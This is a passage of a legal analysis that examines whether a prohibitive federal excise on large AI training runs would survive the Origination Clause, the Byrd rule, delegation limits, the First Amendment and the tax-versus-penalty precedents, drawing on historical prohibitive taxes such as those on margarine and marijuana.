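Bills "for raising Revenue" must start in the House, although the Senate may amend them. Taxes have occasionally failed because of this rule. In 1915 a federal court struck down the Cotton Futures Act, which taxed cotton contracts that did not meet federal standards, because the bill had started in the Senate. Congress then passed the same tax again with a bill that started in the House.

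Bills that impose some kinds of charges can start in the Senate. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on people convicted of federal crimes even though the bill had started in the Senate. The money went mainly to a fund for crime victims, and only a surplus above $100 million was to go to the Treasury's general fund. The Court held that a law that creates a program and raises money for it is not a revenue bill.

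Senators could try to use this exception by dedicating the proceeds of the excise to AI safety research. They could also argue that the excise is not a revenue bill because its main purpose is to slow AI, but challengers could later quote them when arguing that the charge is a penalty rather than a tax. Lower courts have also held that the rule covers tax legislation in general, whether or not it increases revenue.

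Starting the excise in the House, or adding it to a tax bill the House has already passed, would be simpler. The Senate has wide freedom to rewrite such bills. In 1982 it took a House bill that would have cut revenue by almost $1 billion over five years and replaced everything but the opening formula with provisions expected to raise about $100 billion over three years. Taxpayers sued, and the courts upheld the law.

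### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Budget reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, a plan that both chambers adopt and the president does not sign. The resolution can instruct committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, which rules out a filibuster.

The Senate adopted the Byrd rule in 1985 to stop majorities from passing unrelated policy this way. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous" to the budget. The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the Senate removes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

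A provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue. The excise would probably be extraneous if its rate were so high that official estimators expected nobody to pay. If the rate were instead $1 million per unit and the estimators expected five runs of 10^27 operations a year, each owing $900 million, the projected revenue would be $4.5 billion a year.

The excise would still face a harder test, because a provision is also extraneous if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The rule contains no formula for deciding this, and a large budget effect does not guarantee that a provision will pass. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage in a reconciliation bill, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The excise has a better claim because it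 would raise revenue directly, while the minimum wage would have affected the budget only through wages, prices and benefits. But if sponsors had spent months describing the excise as a way to stop frontier AI, opponents would have a strong case that the revenue was incidental.

The supporting rules are also at risk. The Byrd rule makes some allowance for the terms on which the government collects revenue, so requirements for tax returns and training records would probably survive. Broad powers to inspect data centers would be harder to keep, and new crimes might fall outside the Finance Committee's jurisdiction, which is another ground for objection. When Congress used reconciliation in 2025 to set some federal firearms taxes to zero, the parliamentarian advised against also removing the weapons from the registration system.

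Sponsors may therefore have to choose between a rate high enough to stop most frontier training and one low enough to pass with a simple majority. They could enact a moderate excise tax through reconciliation and try to raise the rate later, but the increase would face the same objection, and companies would have time to prepare. A prohibitive rate probably needs 60 Senate votes, which removes much of the tax's political advantage over a ban. The Byrd rule is an internal Senate rule, so a company could not get the tax overturned in court for breaching it.

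### Letting the Treasury adjust the tax

Congress might want the Treasury to change the threshold as training runs grow, or the rate as computing gets cheaper. Congress can delegate these decisions if it gives the Treasury an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning a clear policy and limits on the Treasury's discretion.

The Supreme Court applies the same test when Congress delegates the power to tax as when it delegates other powers. *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) concerned charges on pipeline companies to pay for federal safety programs. The Secretary of Transportation set the charges, but Congress had decided which companies could be charged and which measures of pipeline use the charges could be based on. It had also capped the total at 105% of the programs' budget. A company argued that Congress had to give much stricter instructions when delegating the power to tax.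 The Court unanimously disagreed, and added that the rule that revenue bills must start in the House does not limit delegation once Congress has properly passed a bill.

Congress does not have to set a maximum rate. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a system in which the commission decides how much telephone companies must pay to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2% of the relevant revenue. The law gave no number but required the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum.

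The same wording would not work for the excise. The commission could calculate a sufficient amount because Congress had described the services the money would pay for, but a tax meant to reduce training has no program whose cost would limit it. Congress could instead tell the Treasury to set a rate sufficient to stop frontier training. That policy is clear, but Congress would come close to admitting that the tax is a ban. Congress also needs to give an agency more guidance when the agency's decision affects the whole economy, and AI companies would surely argue that setting this rate does.

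Setting a numerical rate or cap in the law would be safer, and it might also win the votes of the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research*, who wanted one. But the limit must be low enough to constrain the agency. The majority said that a hypothetical law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would leave it with boundless power despite the cap.

For example, Congress could fix the rate itself and tell the Treasury to set the threshold each year at a tenth of the largest training run completed by then, but never below 10^26 operations. If the largest run had used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, and a run of 10^27 would have 500 taxable units instead of 900. The Treasury would have little discretion under this rule, though it could still decide technical matters, such as how to count operations on a new kind of chip. The drawback is that each record-breaking run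 would lower the tax on later runs.

The president could not impose the excise without Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The law let him "regulate" or even prohibit imports, but the Court held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. An agency with general authority to regulate AI would face the same problem if it tried to charge developers for the compute they use.

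In *Delegations of the Taxing Power*, Jon Endean of Brooklyn Law School emphasizes that the Court treated tariffs as taxes even when their purpose is regulatory. His example is the 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, which keeps nearly all of them out of the American market. Importing one is still legal, and the tariff has raised over $30 million from more than 1,000 imports. Endean also notes that only three justices joined the part of the opinion that demanded "clear congressional authorization" for the tariffs, so the full Court did not adopt a special rule for delegating the power to tax. Congress should still say explicitly that the Treasury may adjust a tax's threshold, since adding that language is easy.

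### The free-speech objection

AI developers might also challenge the excise under the First Amendment. Their best precedent is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink each publication used beyond the first $100,000 worth a year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and one newspaper company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because it singled out the press and, within the press, a few large publishers. The Court did not require evidence that Minnesota meant to punish the publishers.

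The example excise has a similar structure to Minnesota's tax. It taxes something developers use to make their product, and its high threshold means only a handful of companies would pay. But Minnesota's rate was 4%, while the excise is meant to be high enough to stop the training it covers.

A defender of the tax could reply that training a model is not speech but arithmetic that adjusts the model's parameters. The law on AI and speech is unsettled. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The reply may not be enough, because paper and ink are not speech either, and the Court still objected to a tax on them because it burdened publishing. A developer could say that it chooses training data and shapes a model's answers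 much as an editor shapes a newspaper.

The government could also argue that the excise does not single out speakers, because it applies to all large models, including ones that control robots or design proteins. The wording is that broad, but most of the companies paying the tax in the first few years would be developers of models that write text.

A better reply is that Congress has a reason to treat the largest runs differently. Minnesota only wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general. The Court said that a special characteristic of the press could justify taxing it differently, and it has since applied that idea outside taxation. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that named a single app and required its Chinese owner to sell it or have it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that China's potential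 access to the data of 170 million users justified treating TikTok differently.

Congress would need comparable evidence that runs above 10^26 operations carry risks that smaller ones do not. Sponsors would have to emphasize that danger in court but revenue in the Senate. The two purposes are compatible, but opponents would use the sponsors' statements about one to challenge the other. Developers would also argue that Congress could reduce the danger with less effect on speech, for instance by requiring safety tests, and a higher tax rate would strengthen that argument. The excise would probably survive if courts accepted the evidence of danger, but the free-speech objection is more serious than those based on apportionment or uniformity.

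Exemptions based on a model's subject matter would weaken the government's case. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Court struck down Arkansas's sales tax on magazines, which exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals, because officials had to look at what a magazine published to decide whether it owed tax. An excise that exempted medical models but taxed general chatbots would be open to the same challenge. The exemption for government models avoids this problem because it depends only on who owns and uses the model.

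## Keeping the charge a tax and not a penalty

A tax can satisfy all of these express rules and still fail if a court decides it is really a penalty. A penalty punishes an unlawful act, and Congress cannot impose one under the taxing power alone. It needs another power, usually the commerce power.

The distinction therefore matters only if the commerce power does not cover the training. The Supreme Court said in 1922 that the difference between a tax and a penalty may not matter for a government that can impose both. Congress also doesn't have to name the right power in the law. However, *Not the Power to Destroy* (Cooter and Siegel 2012) argues that courts should respect a clear statement by Congress that it is not using a particular power. Sponsors of the example excise should therefore avoid disclaiming the commerce power, so that a developer challenging the excise would have to show that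 neither power supports it.

### The child labor tax

The distinction between a tax and a penalty comes from *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture*, the 1922 Supreme Court ruling against the child labor tax. A furniture company in North Carolina had employed a boy under 14 in 1919, and a federal tax collector charged it $6,312.79, a tenth of its profit for the year. The company paid under protest and sued for a refund. The Court ruled for the company, eight to one.

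The tax applied to employers that broke a set of rules on child labor. Mines and quarries could not employ children under 16. Mills and factories could not employ children under 14, and could employ those aged 14 or 15 for at most eight hours a day and six days a week. In the opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, the Court objected to four features:

- The law laid down a detailed course of conduct and charged employers that departed from it.
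- An employer owed a tenth of its profit whether it had employed one child for a day or 500 for a year.
- Only employers that knew a child was too young had to pay. Lawyers call this kind of requirement scienter, and it is typical of punishments.
- Officials from the Labor Department, as well as tax officials, could inspect the workplace.

The Court did not say that the rate alone made the charge a penalty. It said that if Congress had taxed a commodity or some other thing of value, earlier decisions might have stopped the Court from treating a heavy burden as proof of a prohibition. One of those decisions, *McCray v. United States* (1904), upheld a steep tax on margarine colored to look like butter.

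The example excise is closer to a commodity tax than the child labor tax was, because it charges for each unit of computing. A challenger could answer that it also enforces a rule of conduct, which is to stay below 10^26 operations. But any tax with a threshold does that, and this one rises the further a developer goes over the threshold.

The Court counted the Labor Department's role against the tax even though the department's officials could inspect a factory only at the request of the head of the tax agency. An excise that let the Treasury call in AI inspectors from the Commerce Department would have the same weakness.

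The Court used similar reasoning against other taxes that enforced federal rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the Court struck down a tax of 20 cents a bushel on grain futures in *Hill v. Wallace* (1922) because Congress was using the tax to coerce exchanges into compliance. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it called a 15% tax on coal sales the same kind of penalty. These cases count against exempting any developer with a federal safety certificate from the compute tax. Many sponsors would like that exemption, and it would reward caution, but only developers that had not followed the rules would pay the tax.

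### Taxes on illegal conduct

In *United States v. Constantine* (1935), the Court struck down a federal tax of $1,000 on liquor dealers who broke state law. The normal tax on a retail liquor dealer was $25, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the extra charge was 40 times as large. Congress had passed the $1,000 tax during Prohibition, when the Constitution gave it power to enforce a national ban on alcohol. Once Prohibition ended, Congress had no power to punish breaches of state liquor laws, so the charge was valid only if it was a true tax. A divided Court held that it was a penalty, because the amount was exorbitant and because it applied only to dealers who had committed a crime.

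The Court also said Congress may tax an illegal business to raise revenue. If a state banned training above 10^26 operations, the example excise could still apply there at the usual rate. A higher rate for runs that broke the state's ban would have the same flaw as the tax struck down in *Constantine*.

*Department of Revenue of Montana v. Kurth Ranch* (1994) involved a Montana tax on illegal drugs, collected on top of criminal punishment. Part of the charge was more than eight times the drugs' market value. The Court rejected the tax as a second punishment for the same offense, which the constitutional rule against double jeopardy forbids. Nobody doubted that Montana, as a state, could both tax and punish, so the case is only an indirect guide to what Congress may do with the taxing power.

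Kurth Ranch is still useful on whether a tax's size makes it a penalty. The Court said that the high rate and obvious deterrent aim made the tax look like a punishment, but weren't enough on their own to make it one. It also relied on the fact that the tax depended on a crime and that Montana collected it only after an arrest. The Court contrasted this with cigarette taxes. A government may want people to smoke less but still allow smoking because it values the jobs, the revenue and the satisfaction of consumers. That reasoning doesn't apply when the government has completely forbidden the taxed activity.

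Congress might pass both a ban on frontier training and the example excise, so that the tax would remain if a court struck down the ban. While both were in force, a developer that broke the ban could face a fine and a tax bill for the same run, and would cite *Kurth Ranch* to argue against paying both. Without the ban, the excise would apply to lawful training, which is what the excise's defenders want. The combination could work, but the excise should not mention the ban or depend on a breach of it.

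### Why the insurance mandate failed as regulation

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned the Affordable Care Act, which stopped insurers from turning away sick people. That gave healthy people a reason to wait until they were ill to buy insurance. To keep them in the market, Congress required most people to have insurance and charged those who did not. By 2016 the yearly charge was to be the greater of $695 or 2.5% of income, capped at the average price of a basic plan.

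The government relied mainly on the commerce power, and lost on that point. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress can use that power only to regulate activity that already exists. People without insurance were not active in the insurance market, and the mandate forced them into it.

The government replied that almost everyone needs medical care sooner or later, and that people who can't pay for it pass the cost on to others. Roberts answered that Congress cannot use what people will probably do later as a reason to control what they do today. He also thought Congress could use the government's argument to make people buy almost anything. He rejected the Necessary and Proper Clause as a basis for the law because he thought a law of this kind was not a "proper" way to carry out the commerce power. No other justice joined this part of his opinion, but the four dissenters reached the same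 conclusion about the commerce power, which made five votes.

This limit does not threaten a ban on frontier training, because a developer running 100,000 chips is plainly engaged in activity. *NFIB* matters for the example excise because the same charge failed under the commerce power but survived under the taxing power.

### Why the payment survived as a tax

Roberts then upheld the charge under the taxing power, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. This was a surprise because no lower federal court had accepted the argument, as Cushman (2014) points out in *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power*. Congress had called the charge a "tax" in earlier versions of the bill but changed the word to "penalty", which one judge counted 17 times in the relevant provision.

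The Court considered how the charge worked rather than what it was called. People paid it to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with their tax returns, and the money went into the general Treasury. The amount depended on usual tax factors such as income and number of dependents, and people whose income was too low to require a return owed nothing. The charge also raised at least some revenue.

The Court then compared the charge with the child labor tax:

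- **Size.** For most people the charge was far less than the price of insurance, and it could never be more. Paying it could be a "reasonable financial decision".
- **Knowledge of wrongdoing.** People owed the same amount whether or not they had gone without insurance on purpose.
- **Who collects.** Only the IRS collected it, and the law barred the IRS from using criminal prosecution to do so.

The Court also found that people who paid faced no other legal consequence. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that about four million people would pay in 2016. Congress did not seem troubled by that number, and the Court doubted that Congress had meant to create "four million outlaws". It concluded that people could lawfully choose between buying insurance and paying the tax. The budget office also expected the charge to raise $54 billion from 2015 to 2022, or about $6.75 billion a year.

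In *NFIB*, the Court did not address *Bailey*'s objection to taxes that enforce a detailed course of conduct, arguably the closest similarity between the two laws. Cushman thinks the omission was serious. Drawing on Thomas Reed Powell, a law professor of the 1920s, he argues that the older cases rested on a single principle, that a so-called tax is a penalty if people owe it for departing from a detailed course of conduct and it is heavy enough to make them generally change their behavior. If he is right, the Court may have overruled *Bailey* without saying so.

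His evidence is that after *Bailey*, opponents of child labor thought it hopeless to try a new tax, even one removing the knowledge requirement and the Labor Department inspectors, and spent about 15 years seeking a constitutional amendment instead. This is good evidence of how lawyers understood *Bailey* at the time, but a redrafted tax might still have survived if anyone had tried it.

This dispute matters for a prohibitive tax because under *NFIB* the size of a charge is itself a factor, while under the principle Cushman describes, a heavy charge is a penalty only if it also enforces a detailed course of conduct. The example excise sets only a single threshold and a price per unit.

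### The dissent and the question left open

The dissenters, Justices Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas and Alito, agreed with the majority that a tax is a contribution to support the government and a penalty is a punishment for an unlawful act, definitions both sides quoted from a 1931 case. But the statute said that people "shall" have insurance and would otherwise owe a penalty, so the dissenters concluded that going without insurance was unlawful and that the charge punished it. In their view, the Court could not properly read the statute as imposing a tax. Roberts replied that the Court had previously read similar wording as leaving people a lawful choice, to avoid an interpretation that would make a statute unconstitutional.

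Drafters of the example excise can avoid this argument by never stating that developers shall not train. Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the Supreme Court in 2018, made a related point in 2011 as an appeals court judge in another case about the mandate. He wrote that the taxing power had traditionally supported financial incentives but not legal commands, and that the two differ even when they cost the same, because many people want to obey the law for its own sake. His distinction favors an excise that leaves training legal.

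The majority in *NFIB* did not settle how large the excise can be. The charge in that case was small enough to count as a tax under the Court's "narrowest interpretations of the taxing power", so the Court saw no need to say how heavy a charge can become before it counts as a punishment. It also repeated Justice Holmes's line that "the power to tax is not the power to destroy while this Court sits".

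A developer would base its case on that passage. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the requirement of a relatively modest amount may be one of the more substantive ones in *NFIB*, and that Congress can meet most of the others fairly easily. The government would answer that the Court has never relied on the rate alone when it found a penalty, and that it has upheld other taxes, such as the one in *Sonzinsky*, despite complaints that they suppressed a trade.

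### Whether a charge dampens conduct or prevents it

Cooter and Siegel offer a theory of where the line should be. A charge is a tax if it dampens conduct, meaning that many people do less of it but some carry on and pay. It is a penalty if it prevents conduct, so that almost nobody does it and the government collects little or nothing. They suggest predicting the effect with three questions:

1. Is the charge higher than almost everyone's expected gain from the conduct?
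2. Does it depend on a state of mind, especially intent?
3. Does it increase when someone repeats the conduct?

The charge is almost certainly a penalty if all three answers are yes, and almost certainly a tax if all are no. If the answers are mixed, classifying the charge requires evidence about how people will respond to it, and its size will usually matter most.

What Congress calls the charge matters little. A parking fine sounds like a punishment, but it works like a tax because many drivers weigh it against the value of their time and decide to overstay. Speeding fines work like penalties because they rise with repeat offenses, and drivers who keep speeding eventually lose their licenses. Cooter and Siegel also imagine that, after the Supreme Court struck down the ban on guns near schools, Congress imposed a $25,000 "tax" on knowingly carrying a gun there, rising by $25,000 each time.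 They doubt that the Court would let Congress get around its decision this way.

Under this theory, judges would ask only whether Congress could reasonably have expected the charge to dampen the conduct, and would not need to be sure that it had. They would also disregard the harm the conduct does to others, because a self-interested person responds to the charge and not to that harm. Evidence that large models are dangerous would therefore not help the government here, though it would help against a free-speech challenge.

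The theory fits *NFIB* well, although the Court gave weight to who collects the charge, which Cooter and Siegel consider irrelevant. They had posted a draft online five months before the decision and point out how closely the Court's reasoning resembles theirs, but Roberts did not cite them.

The figures from *NFIB* also show that a charge can stop about 80% of the conduct it targets and still count as a tax. Cooter and Siegel would count everyone who either pays or changes course because of the charge. The budget office predicted that without the mandate about 16 million more people would be uninsured, and that with it about four million would pay. Very roughly, then, the charge would affect 20 million people, of whom four-fifths would buy insurance and a fifth would pay. Cooter and Siegel give no exact cutoff for "almost everyone", but they say that 98% would qualify and 51% would not.

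The theory fits the older cases less well. In 1953 the Court listed the revenue from several taxes it had upheld. The firearms taxes had raised $28,911, and a tax on adulterated butter and certain cheeses only $3,501. Sums that small suggest that the taxes prevented most of the conduct or that people evaded them. Cooter and Siegel could reply that Congress might reasonably have expected more revenue. But they also say that the Court's decisions contradict one another and that they are trying to improve on those decisions. Their article is therefore better evidence of how a Court that takes limits on the commerce power seriously might rule than of what the law has been.

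The theory is hard to apply to frontier training because so few developers would be subject to the excise. Suppose that five developers would train above the threshold without it. If four stop and one pays, a fifth of them pay, as with health insurance. If the remaining developer also stops, the excise has prevented the conduct completely. The constitutional result could then depend on what Congress might reasonably have expected a single company to do. Cooter and Siegel say that a charge can be a penalty even if a few people with unusual resources still pay it, but it is hard to say which resources are unusual in a group of five developers.

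Whether the excise dampens conduct or prevents it also depends on how the conduct is defined. Suppose a developer would have used 10^27 operations but uses 10^26 to avoid the tax. The excise has dampened the conduct if it is defined as training AI models, since the developer used 90% fewer operations, but has prevented it if it is defined as training beyond 10^26 operations. Cooter and Siegel look at the conduct subject to the charge, which here includes only operations above the threshold, so a challenger who claims the charge is a penalty would have the better argument.

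An excise that nobody was likely to pay would fail their test even if Congress drafted everything else perfectly. They call such an excise a "penalty equivalent", meaning a charge on legal conduct that is high enough to prevent it.

### Two drafts of the example excise

The factors are easiest to compare in two drafts of the excise, one designed to count as a tax and the other as a penalty. The first charges $1 million for each 10^24 training operations above 10^26. The second forbids training above 10^26 operations without a federal safety certificate and imposes a flat charge of $50 billion on anyone who knowingly violates that rule.

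| Factor | Draft built to pass | Draft built to fail | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the charge | Each unit of computing above the threshold | Training without a certificate | *Bailey* |
| Charge for a run of 10^27 operations | $900 million | $50 billion | *NFIB* |
| Charge for a run one unit over the threshold | $1 million | $50 billion | *Bailey* |
| Knowledge of wrongdoing | Irrelevant | Required | *Bailey*, *NFIB* |
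| Second run by the same developer | Same rate | Double the charge | Cooter and Siegel |
| Who collects and inspects | IRS | Commerce Department | *Bailey*, *NFIB* |
| Legality of the run | Lawful | Unlawful | *Constantine*, *Kurth Ranch*, *NFIB* |
| Consequences after payment | None | Loss of federal contracts and deletion of the model | *NFIB* |

The failing draft has every defect of the child labor tax and several more. A run one unit over the threshold costs about $141 million in chip time, and the charge would be more than 350 times that. Paying would not give the developer a lawful choice either, because it would still lose the model. The draft would almost certainly fail as a tax, though Congress could probably still enact something like it as a regulation with a fine attached if the commerce power covers frontier training.

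The passing draft would very probably survive. The developer in the running example would pay $1.4 billion for computing and $900 million in tax, keep the model and owe nothing more. Unlike the charge in *NFIB*, this one is not capped at the price of an alternative, but the Court did not treat the cap as essential, and ordinary taxes on alcohol and tobacco don't have one.

The passing draft still needs care in how it treats companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Under the child labor law, an employer owed nothing if it had relied on an official certificate of the child's age. These companies would get similar relief if they could rely on a Treasury estimate of the computing already in the model. Congress should therefore make the published estimate part of the formula for their tax, rather than an excuse that depends on what they believed.

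The law's opening findings also matter. In *Bailey*, the Court said the proof of a penalty was in the text of the law itself, while in *Sonzinsky* it refused to search for Congress's hidden motives. A finding that very large training runs impose risks on the public would be consistent with a tax, but one that such runs are wrongful and must stop would help a challenger argue that the charge is a punishment.

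### The factor a prohibitive rate puts most at risk

Suppose Congress took the passing draft and changed only the rate, from $1 million to $50 million per unit. The tax on a run of 10^27 operations would rise to $45 billion. The IRS would still collect it, liability would still not depend on knowledge, and training would still be legal. But a prohibitive rate puts the draft most at risk on the size of the charge, and careful drafting elsewhere cannot fully make up for that.

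The size of the tax is better measured against the profit a developer would give up to avoid it than against the cost of the run. In *NFIB*, the Court compared the charge with the price of insurance, which people would have to buy to avoid it. A developer would avoid the excise by training a smaller model. Suppose it expects a model trained with 10^27 operations to earn $5 billion more than one trained with 10^26, after paying for the extra computing. A $900 million tax would leave $4.1 billion of that gain, so paying it would be a sensible business decision. A $45 billion tax would leave the developer $40 billion worse off than if it had trained the smaller model.

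A very high rate also weakens the argument that the tax leaves developers a lawful choice. A developer could still train legally by paying, but a court might give little weight to an option that no rational company would take. In *NFIB*, the fact that four million people were expected to pay was evidence that the choice was real, and a tax that no one was expected to pay would lack that evidence.

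The government would still have a respectable defense. The example excise has a simple base, and it doesn't enforce a code of conduct or punish a crime, as the taxes the Court ruled against in *Bailey*, *Constantine* and *Kurth Ranch* did. A court that followed these older cases closely could uphold the $45 billion charge, but one that took up the question left open in *NFIB*, or adopted Cooter and Siegel's theory, would probably strike it down unless Congress could reasonably have expected some developers to pay.

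If computing becomes cheaper and models become more profitable, a rate that nobody would pay in 2027 might be affordable a few years later. Cooter and Siegel leave open whether a court should judge a charge by the effect expected when Congress passed it or when the court hears the case. Sponsors would be safer with evidence from the start, such as an official estimate that at least one or two developers will train above the threshold and pay.

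## Setting the rate

Congress has several times taxed a product heavily enough to drive it out of ordinary trade. The Supreme Court upheld such taxes on state bank notes, colored margarine and marijuana. A developer challenging the example excise would have to argue that those decisions don't apply to it. The government would have to show that they still hold after *NFIB*, which made the size of a charge part of the test for whether it is a tax.

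### Ten percent on state bank notes

Before the Civil War, most American paper money was printed by state-chartered banks, which made loans by handing out their notes. During the war Congress created a national currency. In 1863 it taxed state bank notes at about 1% a year. It later replaced this with a 10% tax on any state bank notes that a bank paid out after August 1, 1866.

A tax that is a small share of the price can still make a business unprofitable. The 10% tax on bank notes applied to their face value each time a bank paid them out. A bank that lent $100 in notes for a year at 7% interest would earn $7 and owe $10 in tax. If the notes came back and the bank lent them again, it would owe another $10.

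The Veazie Bank in Maine refused to pay, then paid under protest and sued the tax collector. It argued that the tax was so excessive that Congress must have meant to destroy the bank's right to issue notes. In *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), the Supreme Court answered that courts cannot limit how Congress uses a power it has, so the remedy for an oppressive tax is to elect someone else. It also held that Congress has power over the currency and could restrain competing notes by any suitable law. Two justices dissented. They calculated that this and the other federal taxes on state banks came to about 16% a year, and warned that such taxes could wipe out the states' power to charter banks.

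The second answer makes *Veazie Bank* a weaker precedent than it first appears, because Congress could have banned the notes outright. If the commerce power covers frontier training, Congress could ban the training too, and the government would hardly need *Veazie Bank*.

The 10% tax nearly eliminated state bank notes, which fell from about $143 million in circulation in 1865 to about $4 million in 1867. Many banks took national charters. Others stopped issuing notes and lent through checking accounts, which the tax did not apply to, and state banking later recovered.

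A few banks kept paying out taxed notes. In *National Bank v. United States* (1879), the government sued a Little Rock bank for $160,000, a tenth of the roughly $1.6 million in local government notes it had paid out. The Court approved *Veazie Bank* and described the tax as one on using the notes as money, not on the notes themselves. That description supports the example excise, which taxes a use of chips.

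### Ten cents on yellow margarine

Margarine was naturally white, and manufacturers dyed it yellow to look like butter. In 1902 Congress set the tax on uncolored margarine at a quarter of a cent a pound and on colored margarine at ten cents, 40 times as much. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *McCray v. United States*, note that margarine could be made for half the price of butter. Butter cost roughly 25 to 30 cents a pound, so the tax was about 65% to 80% of the price of margarine and took away most of its price advantage.

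In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the government sued a retailer for a $50 penalty over a 50-pound package of colored margarine. He had bought it with tax stamps worth 12.5 cents, but the government said it needed $5 worth. He argued that the higher rate would destroy the colored margarine industry and that Congress intended it to.

The Court upheld the tax, with three justices dissenting. It reasoned that only the Constitution limits the taxing power, so a court cannot strike down a tax within that power because of its consequences or because the rate seems too high. The Court thought that judges who tried to correct an abuse by Congress in this way would be abusing their own power.

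At the end of the opinion, however, the Court accepted for the sake of argument that courts might have to intervene in an extreme case, where Congress plainly used a tax only to destroy rights that a free government could not destroy. This exception did not help the retailer, because the Court had already allowed states to ban colored margarine as a deception on buyers. It would probably not help an AI developer either, since no established right protects very large training runs as such. The exception would matter more if courts treated training as speech.

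Margarine production fell sharply at first and then recovered. Manufacturers sold it white, often with a packet of dye for customers to mix in at home, and a small amount of colored margarine stayed on the market with the full tax paid. Congress repealed the tax in 1950.

### The match tax

Making white phosphorus matches gave factory workers "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. In 1912 Congress doubted that it could ban a manufacturing process inside a state, so it taxed these matches at two cents per hundred and banned their import and export. A few cents bought several hundred matches at the time, so the tax was probably higher than the price of the matches, and manufacturers stopped making them.

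This was probably the clearest success of any prohibitive federal tax, but it carries little weight in court because the Supreme Court never ruled on it. It also had an unusual advantage, because a safer chemical was available and the Diamond Match Company, the largest manufacturer, had given up its patent on it. Match companies could switch at little cost and had no strong reason to sue. A frontier developer that switches to a smaller training run gets a less capable model.

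### Sonzinsky and the firearms dealers

*Sonzinsky* upheld the $200 annual tax that the National Firearms Act of 1934 imposed on dealers in machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers and some other concealable weapons. Manufacturers and importers paid $500 a year. The Act also imposed a separate $200 tax on each transfer of a weapon, such as the purchase of a machine gun, and *Sonzinsky* is often misremembered as the case that upheld that tax.

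A federal court in Illinois convicted Sonzinsky of dealing in these firearms without paying the yearly tax, and of a second offense under the act. An appeals court threw out the second conviction, and the Supreme Court agreed to consider only the first. In *Sonzinsky v. United States*, the Court expressly declined to rule on the transfer tax, because the two taxes covered different activities, the government could collect each without the other, and the act said its provisions were separable.

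Besides calling the charge a penalty, Sonzinsky said that the taxes on manufacturers, dealers and transfers together were prohibitive. The Court rejected both arguments unanimously, in several steps:

1. Congress may choose what to tax and leave other things untaxed.
2. The law did not use the tax to enforce a set of rules, as the child labor law had. Dealers had to register, but registration was "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose", since it helped the government find the people who owed the tax.
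3. Every tax regulates to some degree, because it puts an obstacle in front of the taxed activity that other activities don't face. Having that effect does not stop it from being a tax.
4. Courts may not look for hidden motives behind a power that Congress has, or speculate about how far the tax will restrict the activity.
5. The tax raised some money. A footnote reports that 27 dealers paid in 1934 and 22 in 1935, which comes to $5,400 and $4,400.

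Silencer Shop Foundation (2025) and its fellow plaintiffs quote the sentence on registration in their complaint against the firearms registration rules. They argue that registration cannot aid a revenue purpose once Congress has set the tax to zero.

*Sonzinsky* is strong authority on legislative motive but weak authority on how large a tax can be. The $200 annual dealer tax it upheld came to $4 per weapon for a dealer who sold 50 a year. The Court did not have to decide whether the much heavier tax on each transfer was valid, and that tax is closer to the example excise, which rises with every unit of computing.

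### A hundred dollars an ounce

The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 came much closer to an outright ban. Importers, growers, doctors and others who handled marijuana had to register and pay a small yearly tax. The act also taxed each transfer at $1 an ounce if the buyer was registered and $100 an ounce if not.

The tax of $100 an ounce was 80 times what some growers charged and about 4 to 12 times the street price. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), a hearing record, the head of the Bureau of Narcotics described growers near Baltimore who sold marijuana for $20 a pound, or $1.25 an ounce. Peddlers sold cigarettes for 10 to 25 cents each, and a government lawyer later said that an ounce made 85 to 100 of them, so an ounce sold for about $8.50 to $25 on the street. The tax also applied to any fraction of an ounce, so the tax on a single cigarette could be $100.

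The Treasury knew the tax was prohibitive. Its testimony to the House, which the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy reproduces, refers to "the prohibitive $100 tax". Its lawyer told the senators that a tax stays constitutional even if it turns out to be prohibitive, as long as it looks like a tax on its face.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the $100 rate in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), a suit to collect $8,701.65 in tax and interest. It said that a tax is valid even if it "definitely deters" the taxed activity, raises negligible revenue, or reaches conduct that Congress might have no other power to regulate. It also denied that the tax depended on a crime, since the buyer owed the tax first and the seller became liable only if the buyer didn't pay. The Court found a rational basis for the gap between $1 and $100 because unregistered buyers were unlikely to pay unless sellers had a strong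 reason to make them.

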